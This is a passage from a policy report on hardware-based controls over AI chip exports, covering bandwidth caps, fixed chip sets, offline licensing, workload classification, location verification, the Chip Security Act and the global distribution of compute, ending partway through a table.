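Enforcement will be difficult because a Chinese lab can rent through a front company, and BIS has few people abroad to investigate. A data center is still easier to investigate than a smuggling route, because it has an address and its operator has payment and login records. The operator will also want to buy new American chips in a few years, so BIS can put some pressure on it by threatening to withhold them.

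## Proposals to limit how many chips can work together

The November 2026 rule relies on data-center operators to find out what their customers are doing. Hardware limits could make some of this monitoring unnecessary, and BIS had asked for ideas in its October 2023 rule, which dropped link speed from the test for AI chips. It invited technical proposals for keeping controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train powerful general-purpose models. Products with such a limit could be exempt from entries 3A090 and 4A090, so a foreign university could buy a few fast chips without a license.

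In an example BIS gave, a manufacturer would sell a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their processors and network cards, that communicate at full speed among themselves but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside, in at least one direction. By comparison, 256 chips with network cards like DeepSeek's, at 50 gigabytes per second each, can send 12,800 gigabytes per second to the rest of a cluster. Each device in the set would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, development time and likely demand.

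### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, developed this idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set", alongside a separate proposal for chips that need a license to keep running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each chip to exchange data at high speed only with others in that pod. The chips regularly test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and shut down if they detect one. A company that bought a hundred pods of 256 chips could not easily combine them into one cluster of 25,600.

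They also describe an alternative, an adjustable cap that doesn't require preset groups. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to and connects to no more than a set number. A regulator can change the number, so a company that gets permission for a large training run can use the hardware it already has. But designers must also protect the channel the regulator uses to change the cap.

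Both versions have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner of a fixed set needs a secure way to add a replacement. No single device can easily tell how large the cluster is, because a server's processor can detect only its own connections and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving out keys for only the permitted number of chips. The H100 can already encrypt traffic between itself and the server's main processor, but it would probably need more circuits to encrypt its direct links to other chips. Chip makers have a commercial reason to add these circuits, because encryption also protects customers' models from theft.

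### Training traffic and text traffic

A bandwidth cap can distinguish training from serving users because the two move very different amounts of data. When several groups of chips train one model together, each group usually has its own copy and works on different examples. After each step, the groups combine their corrections, one for every weight. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each group must send

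1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

and receive the same amount back. If a step takes ten seconds, that requires 200 gigabytes per second in each direction.

Text is tiny by comparison, since four bytes are enough to identify any token. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite Meta's figures for its 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, which can read about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips. At that rate, a group of 256 reads 80,000 tokens per second:

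80,000 × 4 bytes = 0.32 megabytes per second

The model writes more slowly than it reads, so its answers need even less.

A cap therefore must be above 0.32 megabytes per second and well below what training requires. BIS's figure of 1 gigabyte per second seems to meet both conditions easily unless developers reduce training traffic, which they can do by exchanging corrections less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart estimate from experiments published up to 2024 that groups can probably train for 100 steps between exchanges and shrink each exchange 100-fold. For the trillion-parameter model, that leaves 20 gigabytes to send every 1,000 seconds, or 20 megabytes per second.

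The table shows how two caps would affect each job, if the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time.

| Job for a group of 256 chips | Speed needed | Cap of 1 GB/s | Cap of 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, exchange after every step | 200 GB/s | 200 times slower | 200,000 times slower |
| Training, exchange every 100 steps | 2 GB/s | 2 times slower | 2,000 times slower |
| The same, with 100-fold compression | 20 MB/s | No effect | 20 times slower |
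| Reading users' text | 0.32 MB/s | No effect | No effect |

BIS's example would block ordinary training but not training that uses both methods of saving bandwidth. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would lengthen even a training run that uses both methods from three months to five years, and would still allow three times the bandwidth that text needs.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter cap of 125 kilobytes per second for groups of 128 H100s, which would make training a model like Llama 3.1 about 100 times slower. They also consider a developer who splits the model so that each group holds a few layers. The groups would then pass on intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than a full set of corrections. Under the cap, this method would process about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with about 2.6 million per second in Meta's training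 run.

Scher and Thiergart stress that these figures are illustrations. Nobody has tested them on a real cluster. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no quantitative analysis of which cap would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

### Honest uses that a cap would hurt

At 1 megabyte per second, loading the two-terabyte model onto a group would take 23 days. Scher and Thiergart found the same problem with their own cap, under which loading Llama 3.1 would take 75 days. They propose a switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange corrections then, but the groups would have taken about 17,000 ten-second steps since the last exchange, compared with at most 500 steps in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite.

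The cap would restrict pictures and video more than text. If a picture takes one megabyte, the group can send only one per second, however fast its chips can generate them. A video stream of 5 megabits per second would use more than half of the cap, so the group could serve only one viewer at a time. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many groups to text and inspecting the others more closely.

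Some scientific work would also become impractical. A hospital that wanted to train a model on a million scans of 100 megabytes each would need three years just to load them. A weather simulation split across several groups of chips has to constantly exchange data about conditions at the borders between the groups' regions.

Capping only outgoing traffic, which BIS's example would allow, would solve some of these problems. The hospital could load its scans at full speed, and an operator could load a new model in seconds or minutes. The cap would still block the corrections from training, but it would also still restrict generated pictures and video.

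### Training methods that communicate rarely

The most serious objection to these proposals is that training needs less and less communication. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in which several copies of a model each train on their own for a set number of steps before synchronizing. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers had used the method and its variants to train models of up to 10 billion parameters by late 2025, with up to 500 times less communication.

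Developers trained much larger models this way in 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by volunteers who could join and leave freely. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the exchange method, describes a 72-billion-parameter run in which at most 20 copies of the model trained for 30 steps between exchanges. The run processed about a trillion tokens, at roughly 8 million per step, so the copies exchanged corrections about 4,200 times, compared with 125,000 if they had done so after every step.

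*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that eight groups of chips trained a 12-billion-parameter model together. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the groups were in four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. BIS's example would have allowed 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) per second. The method used 236 times less bandwidth than standard training and produced a model of the same quality. A trillion-parameter model has about 80 times as much data to exchange, but the same reduction would lower the bandwidth it needs from 200 gigabytes per second to about 0.85, just under BIS's limit.

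None of these runs was close to the frontier. The trillion-token run took about 4 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That is less than half a percent of the 10²⁶ at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The resulting model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, but these included Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* cautions that researchers had mostly compared models on how well they predict text, and much less on how they perform after fine-tuning. The Covenant-72B team has since fine-tuned its model into a chatbot and found it competitive with others of its size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers it unclear how far such methods can keep up with the largest developers.

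Other researchers doubt that training over the internet will reach the frontier soon. The Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites the researcher Ege Erdil, who thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model on ordinary computers, though a few small data centers might manage it together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. Its main reason for doubt is that the people who train this way are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

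That reply does little to defend bandwidth caps, because a company that had legally bought a hundred capped groups of chips would already have the computing power. Its chips would also be fast, reliable and in one building, making them far easier to coordinate than volunteers' computers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* shows that even an enormous training run need not be in one place, and describes a plan for 23 sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total. But the plan relies on 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, and a cap would prevent the sites from using most of the cable's capacity.

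A better reply is to lower the cap. Scher and Thiergart think training methods are unlikely to improve enough to need as little data transfer as text does. By the figures in the table, training traffic would have to fall about another 60-fold to match text, and compressing the text would widen the gap again. But a cap this low would hurt a larger number of honest users, and regulators would need to keep revising it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects only modest near-term benefits from fixed sets, and warns that even these may shrink quickly as distributed training improves.

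### Large models and small experiments

The right group size is as hard to choose as the bandwidth cap. Serving users doesn't always require many chips. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 13 H100s. Training it with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes, while 64 H100s have only about 5 terabytes. A group of 64 could serve the model but not hold everything needed to train it. That would rule out methods like DiLoCo unless the developer found a way to save memory.

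But small groups make it harder to serve models efficiently, so Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips. Some models benefit from even larger groups. When each of DeepSeek V3's experts runs on its own chip, the chips exchange about 11.5 megabytes per token. If half of that traffic had to cross between two groups of 128 chips, BIS's cap would limit each group to about 170 tokens per second across all its users. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would allow one token every six seconds.

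A limit on the number of chips also allows more computing power as chips improve. A group of 256 H100s would take about 31 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But 256 of Nvidia's Rubin chips have a combined TPP of at least 25.6 million, about four-fifths as much as the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. They also have more than twice the computing power that requires a license for a Chinese customer under the November 2026 rule. Under BIS's 2023 example, the same 256 chips could have been sold without a license. Limiting each group's total TPP would fix this, though buyers would get fewer chips per group with each generation.

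Even a strict limit would not stop a laboratory from running a different experiment on each group of chips. With a hundred groups, its researchers could test a hundred training methods at once, or fine-tune existing models for dangerous uses, while sending almost nothing between groups. O'Gara and colleagues accept this, arguing that hardware controls should target the few developers who use more than 100,000 advanced chips, not start-ups or academic researchers. That is reasonable if danger comes mainly from very large training runs, but less so as better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart count such algorithmic progress among the weaknesses of their proposal.

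They also concede that a cap would not limit training that consists mostly of inference, such as generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the groups of chips that generate attempts need fresh copies of the model as it improves. A cap on traffic in both directions would make each copy take weeks to arrive. If the cap covered only outgoing traffic, new copies would arrive at full speed and reinforcement learning would work almost normally.

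### A limit in the chip or in the building

Scher and Thiergart's cap would work with existing chips. A data center would install network equipment with a physical switch between a slow setting of 1 megabit per second and a normal setting of, for example, 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors would visit at random times, watch the equipment through cameras and check where the cables came from. Because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training, they might also put each group of chips in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The inspectors would not need to see code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in less than two years.

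Limits built into chips are further off than limits on a data center's external infrastructure. Ansari grades built-in limits "speculative", the lowest of four grades of feasibility, and external limits "near-term", two grades higher. As of April 2026, no chip enforced a built-in limit. The buyer would also have years of physical access to the hardware and a strong reason to defeat the limit. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with a small number of devices might be enough to defeat it, whereas some other hardware controls would require tampering with every chip.

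For exports to China, though, a built-in limit may be the only realistic kind. Inspections need the host country's consent, and China allowed no checks on American computers until 1998. Even with a built-in limit, Chinese buyers might refuse the chips, given their government's suspicions about the H20. A limit enforced by inspection is more plausible under a treaty, or in a country like Malaysia, where BIS could require a limit on the size of chip groups as a condition of a license to serve Chinese customers.

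A cap enforced by inspectors is also easier to change than one built into the chips. Inspectors can lower it if training methods improve, and governments can lift it if they agree that a large run is safe. But a government that abandons the agreement can remove the cap just as easily, by sending the inspectors home and reconnecting the cables. A built-in limit would still apply, but any mistake in setting it would last as long as the chips. If manufacturers had built BIS's limit of 1 gigabyte per second into chips sold in 2024, those chips would still be in use, and the training methods of 2026 could work within the limit.

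Buyers would also need a reason to accept a restricted product. *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes easing export limits for chips with features such as fixed sets and bandwidth caps, and giving companies extra time to develop features that need years of research. This would appeal most to buyers who cannot get a license for ordinary chips and need only one set, but would offer little to companies that can already buy unrestricted chips.

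## Proposals for chips that need permission to run or slow down for certain tasks

Fixed sets and bandwidth caps restrict any job that spans many chips. Other proposals would make chips run only with permission, or slow down when they detect a forbidden task. Nvidia has sold chips that slow down for one task, but for commercial reasons.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners competed for new coins by having their cards repeat one kind of calculation as fast as possible. A card's speed at this is called its hash rate. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would check for specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 percent when it found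 them. Games would still run at full speed.

Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of processors without display outputs. These did not meet the specifications for gaming cards, so selling them would not reduce the supply for gamers. A few months later, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*).

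The limiter worked by making the cards a worse investment for miners. Suppose a card cost $500 and earned $5 a day from mining. Ignoring electricity, it would pay for itself in 100 days. At half speed, it would take 200 days. The longer wait might put off a miner when profits were thin, but not one who expected the currency to keep rising.

Nobody knows how many more cards reached gamers because of the limiter. In one quarter of 2021, over 80 percent of the gaming cards Nvidia shipped from its latest generation had the limiter, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Posts All-Time High Quarterly Revenue* reports that Nvidia took this to mean most of the cards had gone to gamers. But the figure doesn't show who bought the cards, and the company said on the same call that cryptocurrency's contribution to gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify". PC Gamer's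 *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* reports the opposite view from miners, though people who were still buying cards don't represent those the limiter might have deterred.

Outside programmers defeated the limit within about 15 months, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). TechPowerUp attributes the end of the shortage to a crash in cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's switch to a system that needs no mining.

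AI training would be harder to limit than Ethereum mining was. Every Ethereum miner ran the same published algorithm, so Nvidia knew exactly what its limiter had to detect. AI developers constantly change their training methods, and some would have a government's help in getting around a limit.

### Offline licensing

A chip that needs permission to run doesn't have to recognize any task. In the best-known design, offline licensing, the chip counts its own calculations and needs a new license when it has used up its allowance. The steps are roughly as follows:

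1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity, a counter and the public half of a pair of cryptographic keys. A licensing authority keeps the private half, which it needs to sign licenses.
2. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number. The owner sends this to the authority with the chip's identity and any evidence the authority requires, such as proof of the chip's location.
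3. If the authority approves, it signs a license that names the chip, the random number and an amount of computation.
4. The owner loads the license onto the chip, which uses the public key to check the signature. The owner can't reuse an old license, because the chip generates a new random number each time.
5. The counter goes down as the chip calculates. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another license.

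The scheme is "offline" because the chip never needs an internet connection. Its owner could carry the license into the building on a memory stick. Ansari describes a version by researchers at RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, which shows that a similar arrangement can work commercially.

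The size of the allowance determines how much computing power a smuggler could get. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed for 30 days performs

989.5 trillion × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

A license for that amount would last about 75 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a realistic rate for training. If someone diverted 10,000 H100s just after renewal, the chips could still perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the 10²⁶ at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. After that, the chips would slow to 1 percent speed and together compute about as fast as 100 H100s. A smaller allowance would reduce how much computation diverted chips could do, but honest owners would have to renew more often and would have less time to fix a failed renewal.

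Engineers have proposed three places to put the counter. The cheapest option is to reuse the H100's existing counters, which track operations, memory use, power and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the easiest to defeat. James Petrie, a researcher who works on such designs, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check licenses and control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that can also resist attack.

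The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamperproof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One strong enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if an attacker defeats it, there is no second line of defense. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this design would slow the chip.

This kind of license limits the amount of computation, but it controls the purpose only if the authority asks what the computation is for and can check the answer.

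### Telling training from inference

Slowing a chip only when it trains a model requires the chip or a monitor in the data center to recognize training. The monitor can look for several differences between training and inference.

| Signal | Typical of training | Typical of inference | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High and steady for days or weeks | Rises and falls with users' demand | An operator can save up inference jobs and run them around the clock |
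| Network traffic | Large, regular bursts as chips combine their corrections | Small and irregular, if the output is text | Some training methods exchange corrections rarely |
| Precision | Mostly 16-bit numbers, with some 32-bit | Often 8-bit or 4-bit numbers | DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers |

No single signal is reliable, so researchers combine them. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used the whole cluster's power use and network traffic, and how busy each chip's arithmetic units and memory were.

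That figure comes from a setting where nobody was trying to hide anything. Ansari found no systematic test of classifiers against users who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads a training run across several cloud companies. The groups of chips that trained the model Intellect-1 over the internet exchanged corrections only once every 38 minutes, so the regular bursts of traffic that a monitor looks for were rare.

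Even if no one cheated, 95 percent accuracy would be too low for an automatic penalty. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are the kind of training that a government wants to restrict, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the 100 restricted jobs and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. If the chips automatically slowed down every flagged job, more than four out of five of the slowed jobs would be permitted ones.

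Power use alone is an even weaker sign of training. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, less than a thousandth of the demand of a 200-megawatt data center. An electricity meter can reveal a large data center, but picking out a job of that size requires measurements closer to the chips. Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training from power use.

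Even a perfect classifier would label much of reinforcement learning as inference, because training and inference overlap. A developer can also divide a large project into pieces that each look harmless. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, BLOOM's training run could in theory have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

Classifying jobs is a poor basis for a chip that throttles itself, but it seems good enough for deciding which customers an operator should question, since a person can then look into the flagged jobs.

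### Checking location by signal delay

Location is easier to verify than use. The signal timing that the diffusion rule suggested works as follows. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The result sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

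If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer in less than 13 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow answer may only mean a bad connection.

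Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so the servers need to be fairly close to the chips. Ansari draws on a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, who estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the answers.

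The method locates a chip only to within tens to hundreds of miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, the mainland city next to it. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone with a copy could answer from anywhere.

Smugglers could disconnect a chip from the internet. In *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, Tao Burga accepts this but argues that a chip that stops responding would itself alert officials, who could concentrate on those cases. This is a good argument if most legally held chips are online, but many may not be. The H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong could not have responded while boxed, and some companies and armed forces deliberately keep their machines off the internet. Officials would need to know which chips had a good reason to be offline, so they would still have to inspect some sites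 in person.

### Rewarding secure chips with easier exports

Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, proposes using export rules to get manufacturers to add such features. His proposal targeted the diffusion rule's exception for small buyers, which let one company import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. He calls the exception probably the rule's weakest link, because a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars.

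| Chips | Yearly limit per buyer (TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Certified "High Security" | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

These limits would apply in the less trusted countries in the middle group. Burga lists those already in Groups D:1 and D:4, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, which he considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers elsewhere would keep the higher limit for all chips.

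To certify a chip model, the manufacturer would have to show officials that the chip had at least one of two features. The first is a way to check regularly that the chip has not moved to a forbidden country, which could qualify 60 days after the rule came out. The second is a way to make the chip much less useful for forbidden work, such as an expiring license or a bandwidth limit, which could qualify after ten months. Removing either protection would have to be expensive, ideally with a cost that rises with the number of chips. The manufacturer would have to report any tampering it learned of, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

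Either feature would be enough, so most manufacturers would presumably choose the location check, which is cheaper and needs little new hardware. The certified chips would be harder to smuggle, but they would still run any program at full speed.

The lower limit would make smuggling harder but not much more expensive. To collect 50,000 H100s in a year, a smuggler would need 30 shell companies buying 1,700 chips each, or 250 buying 200 each. The 250 companies would cost $1 million at $4,000 each, compared with $1.25 billion for the chips at $25,000 each. The bigger obstacle would be finding sellers for 250 unfamiliar buyers without arousing suspicion.

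Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise it. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because encryption was a mature technology that customers already wanted, while most buyers of AI chips have no use for a feature that reports or restricts what they do.

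He argues that the proposal carries little security risk, because it only tightens the limits on ordinary chips. If someone defeated the protection on certified chips, the country would be no worse off than under the existing exception. For the same reason, he would not use certification to justify sales to China or Russia, whose governments have the means and motive to get around it.

The government never enforced the diffusion rule, so the exception Burga wanted to amend never operated as intended. But his idea would fit the November 2026 rules quite well. They require licenses for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 and for five others, four of which are on Burga's list. BIS could waive the license for modest numbers of chips whose location can be verified.

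### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether anyone has diverted them, but it would not limit what the chips do.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products, using techniques that were feasible when the law took effect. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, and the department could choose from several options, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, sensibly objects that the bill does not require the audits to be random or at short notice,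 so a buyer could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account.

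Nvidia's own products give Foster's account some support. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the company announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could indicate which country they are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A tool for cooperative customers doesn't have to withstand deception, so Nvidia's engineers and the industry group could both be right about different things.

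China's government also objected to the act, calling it and two other chip measures a threat to global supply chains when senators moved in July to add them to the annual defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The December 8 text of the defense bill includes the act and two other chip bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and reports that the House could vote that week. Negotiators had softened at least one of the other chip measures, so they may also have changed the March wording of this one. The act had not become law as of December 9, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes.

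### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari used published research to grade 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. The table gives the grades for those relevant to chip controls. A few appear twice because an easy version is more developed than a secure one.

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' billing records; coarse monitoring of power use; workload classification with cooperative users; on-site inspections |
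| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay; chip registries; workload classification that resists evasion |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Secure counters on the chip; off-switches; licensing enforced by hardware; location checks with strong protection against tampering |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Limits on networking built into chips; training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically |

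Ansari usually took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, but the grade for workload classification that resists evasion still looks generous, since nobody has shown that such classification works. The overall pattern is convincing, though. The methods that are ready mostly observe chips or rely on paperwork, and those that would restrict a chip against its owner's will do not exist yet.

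Leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip licensing, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A program that started at the end of 2026 would therefore cover most chips in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, developers could avoid the controls by continuing to use older chips. The United States can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and China is working to end that concentration.

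### Tampering

The strongest technical objection is that a chip's owner can spend years trying to defeat its controls. Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in the software, and existing protections can make that difficult. A well-funded smuggling network could also attack the hardware with commercially available equipment. A government could take chips apart in a specialized laboratory.

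Proponents reply that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because it may be enough to make cheating more expensive than complying. Attacks that require laboratory work on every chip, for example, are impractical for a cluster of thousands. For governments under a treaty, the aim would be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors could find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records.

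The cost needed to deter cheating depends on what a chip is worth to the buyer. At the end of October 2026, H200 servers in mainland China sold for about $85,000 per chip above the licensed price, though some of that pays for the rest of the server. At such prices, a smuggler could spend tens of thousands of dollars unlocking each chip and still profit.

The reply also fails if one discovery unlocks every chip. Nvidia's limiter had this weakness, because miners could copy a software workaround for free. Burga's condition that the cost of an attack should rise with the number of chips addresses this problem, but it is hard to prove that a product meets the condition before it goes on sale. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing to be the most serious threat from governments. Such a flaw would affect a whole production run.

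### Remote shutdown, privacy and trust

A hospital, bank or power company may hesitate to depend on chips that a foreign authority can disable. The authority might refuse to renew a chip's permission to run because of a trade dispute, or make an error. Location checks don't create this danger unless the chip shuts down when it fails one, an arrangement that Brass and Aarne call region locking.

Offline licensing is somewhat safer in this respect than a switch that works on command. The authority can refuse the next license but cannot cancel the allowance already on the chip, so an owner with 75 days of computation left has 75 days to appeal or find replacements. A larger allowance gives the owner more time, but it also lets a smuggler run the chip longer without a new license.

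The privacy risk depends on what the chip reports. A location check sends a random number and a signature, and Burga considers it fully private because it reveals only the chip's general area. A counter reveals how much computing a company does, which might be useful to competitors. Classifying workloads requires much more detailed records of customers' activity, and Ansari notes that European privacy law could make it harder to share those records with American officials. Researchers hope to let a chip prove facts about a job, such as its size, without revealing the code or data, but no such system is ready for large training runs.

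The mere proposal of control features has already damaged trust, leading Beijing to question the H20's security. Buyers in India or Brazil might also become suspicious and keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. Burga answers that blanket export restrictions drive customers away too. A Malaysian company may well prefer a chip that reports its rough location to a long wait for a license from Washington.

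That argument works better for location checks than for shutdown features, and it assumes that buyers believe the chip reports only its location. Petrie and his colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that outside experts can look for hidden functions. Buyers would still have to trust that the factory built the published design.

### Who would hold the keys

If a single American agency or company signed all the licenses, it would have power over much of the world's AI computing. Ansari argues that better engineering cannot remove this objection. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the countries they visit and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad. Within a country, large AI companies could lobby for licensing terms that burden their smaller rivals, and an oppressive government could cut off its critics.

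Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all, or a majority, of a set of governments to approve a license. A chip stops when it does not get a license, so if five governments all had to approve, any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing. Under majority rule, it would take three of the five to block a renewal, and three to keep a diverted chip running. No one has built such a system, or settled which governments would take part and what should happen to the chips if some of them fail to respond.

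## Programs to widen access to advanced chips

Governments also spend money to give people access to advanced chips they could not otherwise afford. India rents out a national pool of GPUs at a discount, and European governments build supercomputers for researchers. The United States gives its scientists free computing time and helps American companies sell AI systems abroad. The computing power these programs provide is small compared with what a few companies own.

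### Who has the computing power

By May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the chips' computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world, where nearly four-fifths of people live.

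A few companies also own most of the compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Neither figure shows who uses the chips, since a data center in Virginia may serve users in Nairobi. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

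The gap between universities and companies is harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry now produces over 90 percent of notable AI models. That is indirect evidence of a gap, because a university can do important research without training a notable model. But universities' chips must all be part of the 29 percent that the five companies don't hold, which also includes the chips held by governments, start-ups, smaller cloud companies and all of China.

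### Which countries can train models at home

For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins looked at what kinds of chips each country hosts. They listed the "cloud regions" of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centers that a customer can choose by location. They found 187 regions and checked which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They counted the A100 and H100 as suitable for training, and the older V100 as suitable mainly for inference.

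| Best chips in local cloud regions | Number of places | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A100 or H100 ("Compute North") | 17 | United States, China, France, Japan, India |
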